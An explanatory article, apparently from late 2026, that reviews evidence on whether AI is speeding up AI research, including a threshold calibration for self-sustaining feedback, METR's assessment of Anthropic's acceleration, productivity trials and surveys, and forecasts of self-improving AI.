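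AI companies are a more serious exception. They can use a new model in their own research before they sell it, and they don't need permission from a hospital or a court. Slow adoption elsewhere limits their revenue, and eventually the number of chips they can buy, but it doesn't directly stop the software loop. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI still needs experience of the outside world to become good at many jobs. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to collect data on real roads and could expand the cars' use only as fast as safety allowed.

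Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a machine with strong general intelligence, and that such a machine wouldn't be normal if it were built and adopted soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was. Employers would have to reorganise far less to use a machine that could learn a new job by itself than they do to use today's tools, so slow adoption of those tools is weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt such a machine.

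## Measurements of whether AI is speeding up AI research

Self-improving AI would have measurable effects long before it took over all of AI research. Companies that use AI in their own research should get more done with each better model, and if this feedback is strong, their progress should speed up. By November 2026 researchers had looked for both effects. At least one company's progress had sped up, but people disagree about the cause, and a speed-up caused by AI can still level off.

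### A threshold of 15% per point

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop has to be for AI progress to keep accelerating when nobody adds researchers or chips. They multiplied three numbers:

1. the returns to research effort, r
2. the gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index
3. the number of index points a company gains when its algorithms improve by a given factor

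If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. For the third number, they used Epoch AI's data on models' scores and training compute. Scores on the index rise by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They had almost no evidence on the second number, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

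To gain one point from better algorithms alone, a company has to make them about 17% more efficient, which uses up some of the easier ideas. With r at 1, the company needs about 17% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If the new model adds exactly that much, progress continues at the same rate without new staff or chips, and if it adds more, progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues give the threshold as 15% per point, the same figure expressed as a continuous growth rate.

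Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues had no measurement of that change, so they compared Opus 4.8 with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes that model's abilities and risks. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Staff would have needed almost a twelvefold gain to reach the threshold.

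The threshold itself moves a lot when the inputs change.

| Change to the inputs | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 13% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 32% |
| Better algorithms raise the index only half as much as more compute does | 31% |

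The tenfold estimate for algorithms comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and includes improvements made after pre-training. If it is right and research effort still only triples, the reported 9% is already above the threshold. But research effort may be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. The last row accounts for the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that some algorithms help mainly at large scale and would therefore help less if compute stopped growing.

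The 9% estimate relies on employees' self-reports, and it pairs their experience of one model with the index score of another. It also treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in research, although research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute count equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the estimate falls to 4.4% per point.

The 9% figure may also be too low for late 2026, because it is an average over more than a year. A return that rose steadily from 3% to 15% would have the same average. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR, where they work, two of the group, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

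### Feedback below the threshold

A feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress faster. The product of the three numbers, k, works like the reproduction factor in Fermi's pile. New staff and chips bring progress, which AI turns into extra research. If k is below 1, the pace of progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times what it would have been without the feedback.

At 9% per point, k is about 0.56, and the pace eventually settles at 2.3 times the old one. At 4.4% per point, k is 0.28 and the pace settles at 1.4 times the old one. The September calibration is therefore compatible with AI doubling the speed of progress, but it implies that the doubled pace would fade if people stopped adding staff and chips.

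### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

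Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Readers can therefore check the benchmark trend but not much of the explanation.

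METR measured the ability of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Their scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

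METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR said the lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic published its own estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure for Anthropic's models alone is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

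METR was confident that training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Compute was growing throughout, so it could have raised the pace only by growing faster than before. If compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute would have to grow roughly 60-fold a year to double the pace by itself. An increase that large would be hard to miss in the internal records METR reviewed.

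That leaves better algorithms, better data and whatever sped up the research. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

People still directed the research. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his full response.

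METR's results can be converted into k from the September calibration. The table assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up and that the new pace is no longer changing.

| Pace compared with the earlier one | Where the figure comes from | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest result across METR's methods | 0.09 |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times | METR's main benchmark estimate | 0.47 |
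| 2.8 times | Upper end of its confidence interval | 0.64 |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the main estimate gives a k of about 0.4. All of these values are well below 1, so METR's finding doesn't contradict the September calibration. A loop of that strength would roughly double the pace. But if the pace is still rising, k is higher than the table implies, and one year of scores is too little to tell whether the pace has settled.

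METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

Anthropic has its own threshold in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that under the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

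That reading of METR's report is reasonable, but it isn't the only one, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest earlier rate, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower: at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, then 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. All these estimates have wide margins of error, so the company's reluctance in September to claim a sustained doubling doesn't conflict with METR's figure in November. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

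### Two companies, one speed-up each

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come from reasoning models rather than AI-assisted research. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up that year, but they did by a similar factor in late 2025, and the change is visible in the public index without internal data. Each company has therefore sped up once. The industry's best score hasn't doubled its pace twice, as it might have if AI-assisted research had added to the gains from reasoning.

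In this account, Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents weren't yet good enough to do much research.

The public record fits this explanation well. The best score on Epoch's index has stayed close to one straight line since 2024. OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, so if AI had doubled the pace of research everywhere, the industry's best score should have risen above that line. A recent speed-up might so far appear only in models that companies haven't released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, that someone could look at Anthropic's public models alone and see a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the company's internal models make this view hard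 to defend.

METR and nostalgebraist agree that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but they differ over what has kept the pace up since then. The fact that the faster pace has lasted doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted for two years after a change in training method. METR had further reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic redacted them. The 80% is therefore an informed guess based partly on evidence that outsiders can't examine. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

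Comparing developers could help test these two explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause of the speedup, a developer that adopted reasoning models early should speed up again once its agents are as good as Anthropic's. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should level off near OpenAI's.

### Reported and measured gains in productivity

Much of the evidence that AI speeds up researchers comes from their own reports, and the best-known experiment found that such reports can be badly wrong. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial, which METR ran in the spring of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers of major open-source software listed 246 tasks from their normal work, most of which would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer than the estimates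 implied, but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would be a little under threefold. We have no reason to expect the same error with different people and much better models, but the trial shows that people can overestimate by that much even when they have just finished the work.

When METR tried to repeat the experiment later in 2025, some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks on which AI would help most. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out such tasks makes the measured benefit too small. METR (2026) concluded in February that newer models did speed developers up, that the true effect was probably larger than it had measured, and that this kind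 of trial had become unreliable.

METR therefore turned to surveys, which it calls flawed but useful. In early 2026, it surveyed technical workers and asked separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of what they produced (METR, 2026). The two can differ greatly, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to draw ten extra charts in an hour that would have taken her a day without it, but the charts may hardly matter.

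| Who | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, spring 2025 | Randomised trial | 19% slower |
| The same developers | Their own estimate | 20% more productive |
| Technical workers, early 2026 | Survey | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos Preview | Survey | about 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos 5 | Informal poll | about 6 times |
| Anthropic staff, best internal model, October 2026 | Informal poll | about 12 times |

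The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the last two figures come from polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR considered them very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

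The polls are the least reliable of these measurements, but they provide the strongest evidence for an approaching explosion. Taken at face value, they would greatly affect the calibration, because the reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model. At 15% per index point, a doubling should take about 4.5 points. If the newest model is less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, the polls would imply that the loop is above the threshold. If labour is only half of research, the improvement would have to be less than about two points.

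Cotra reached a similar figure to the latest poll by working backwards from METR's result. She reasoned in four steps:

1. Ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute isn't growing faster, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for ability to do so. She puts this at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is unchanged, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.
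3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months at that pace, the gain needed is perhaps tenfold.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in a day. This differs from giving each researcher nine helpers, who would duplicate work and need managing. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

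Her argument shows how much AI must be contributing if it caused the doubling, but not that AI caused it. If Anthropic mostly caught up with OpenAI's training methods, its staff could have sped up far less than tenfold. The agreement with the polls supports her figure only weakly, given how people answered them.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that passed review and became part of the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share alone doesn't measure how much faster people work, because Claude could be writing code that engineers used to write, with no increase in the total.

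In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on work that AI doesn't help with. Under a standard economic formula that weights the two equally, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or 2.8. METR tried several such models, and output more than doubled in all of them. However, METR assumed in each that the average line of code is as useful as it was before researchers used AI. If half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful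 code has only quadrupled, and output in the example above doubles instead of rising 2.8 times.

In September Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution. Even if the figure is accurate, it can't explain a doubling of the pace of research. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speedup would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, which fits what employees told METR.

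OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI made the measurements itself. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

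In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam was unconvinced by such announcements. He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat in 2026. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI is close to doing research by itself, but a weaker one to METR's finding, because assistants can speed people up without getting better at finishing whole projects alone. A model that writes code in minutes saves a researcher time even if she has to choose the experiment and correct the result.

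Both companies have an interest in how these numbers look. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever, and investors pay more for a company whose progress is speeding up. A high figure could also hurt Anthropic by triggering its own safety rules and weakening its chief executive's case that the industry can slow down voluntarily. The figures are more useful as a series, measured the same way each time, than as single announcements.

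### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's result surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling at one company, on tasks with clear answers, is well short of that outcome, but it came three years before 2029, and both groups would probably give higher probabilities now.

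Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks it points to much earlier dates than most outside projections, including *AI 2027*. She calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and that events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Jack Clark of Anthropic had been more cautious in May, when he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

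The extrapolation holds only if k rises. If k stays near 0.5, Anthropic will continue at about twice its earlier pace as long as it adds staff and chips at the old rate. The pace would be four times the earlier one if k were 0.75, and ten times if k were 0.9. Models seem to be getting more useful to researchers with each release, so some increase is likely. But in the September calibration, the average gain per point is 9% or less, and a loop with an r of 1 requires 15%. A year is a short time to close that gap, though one or two unusually useful models could do it.
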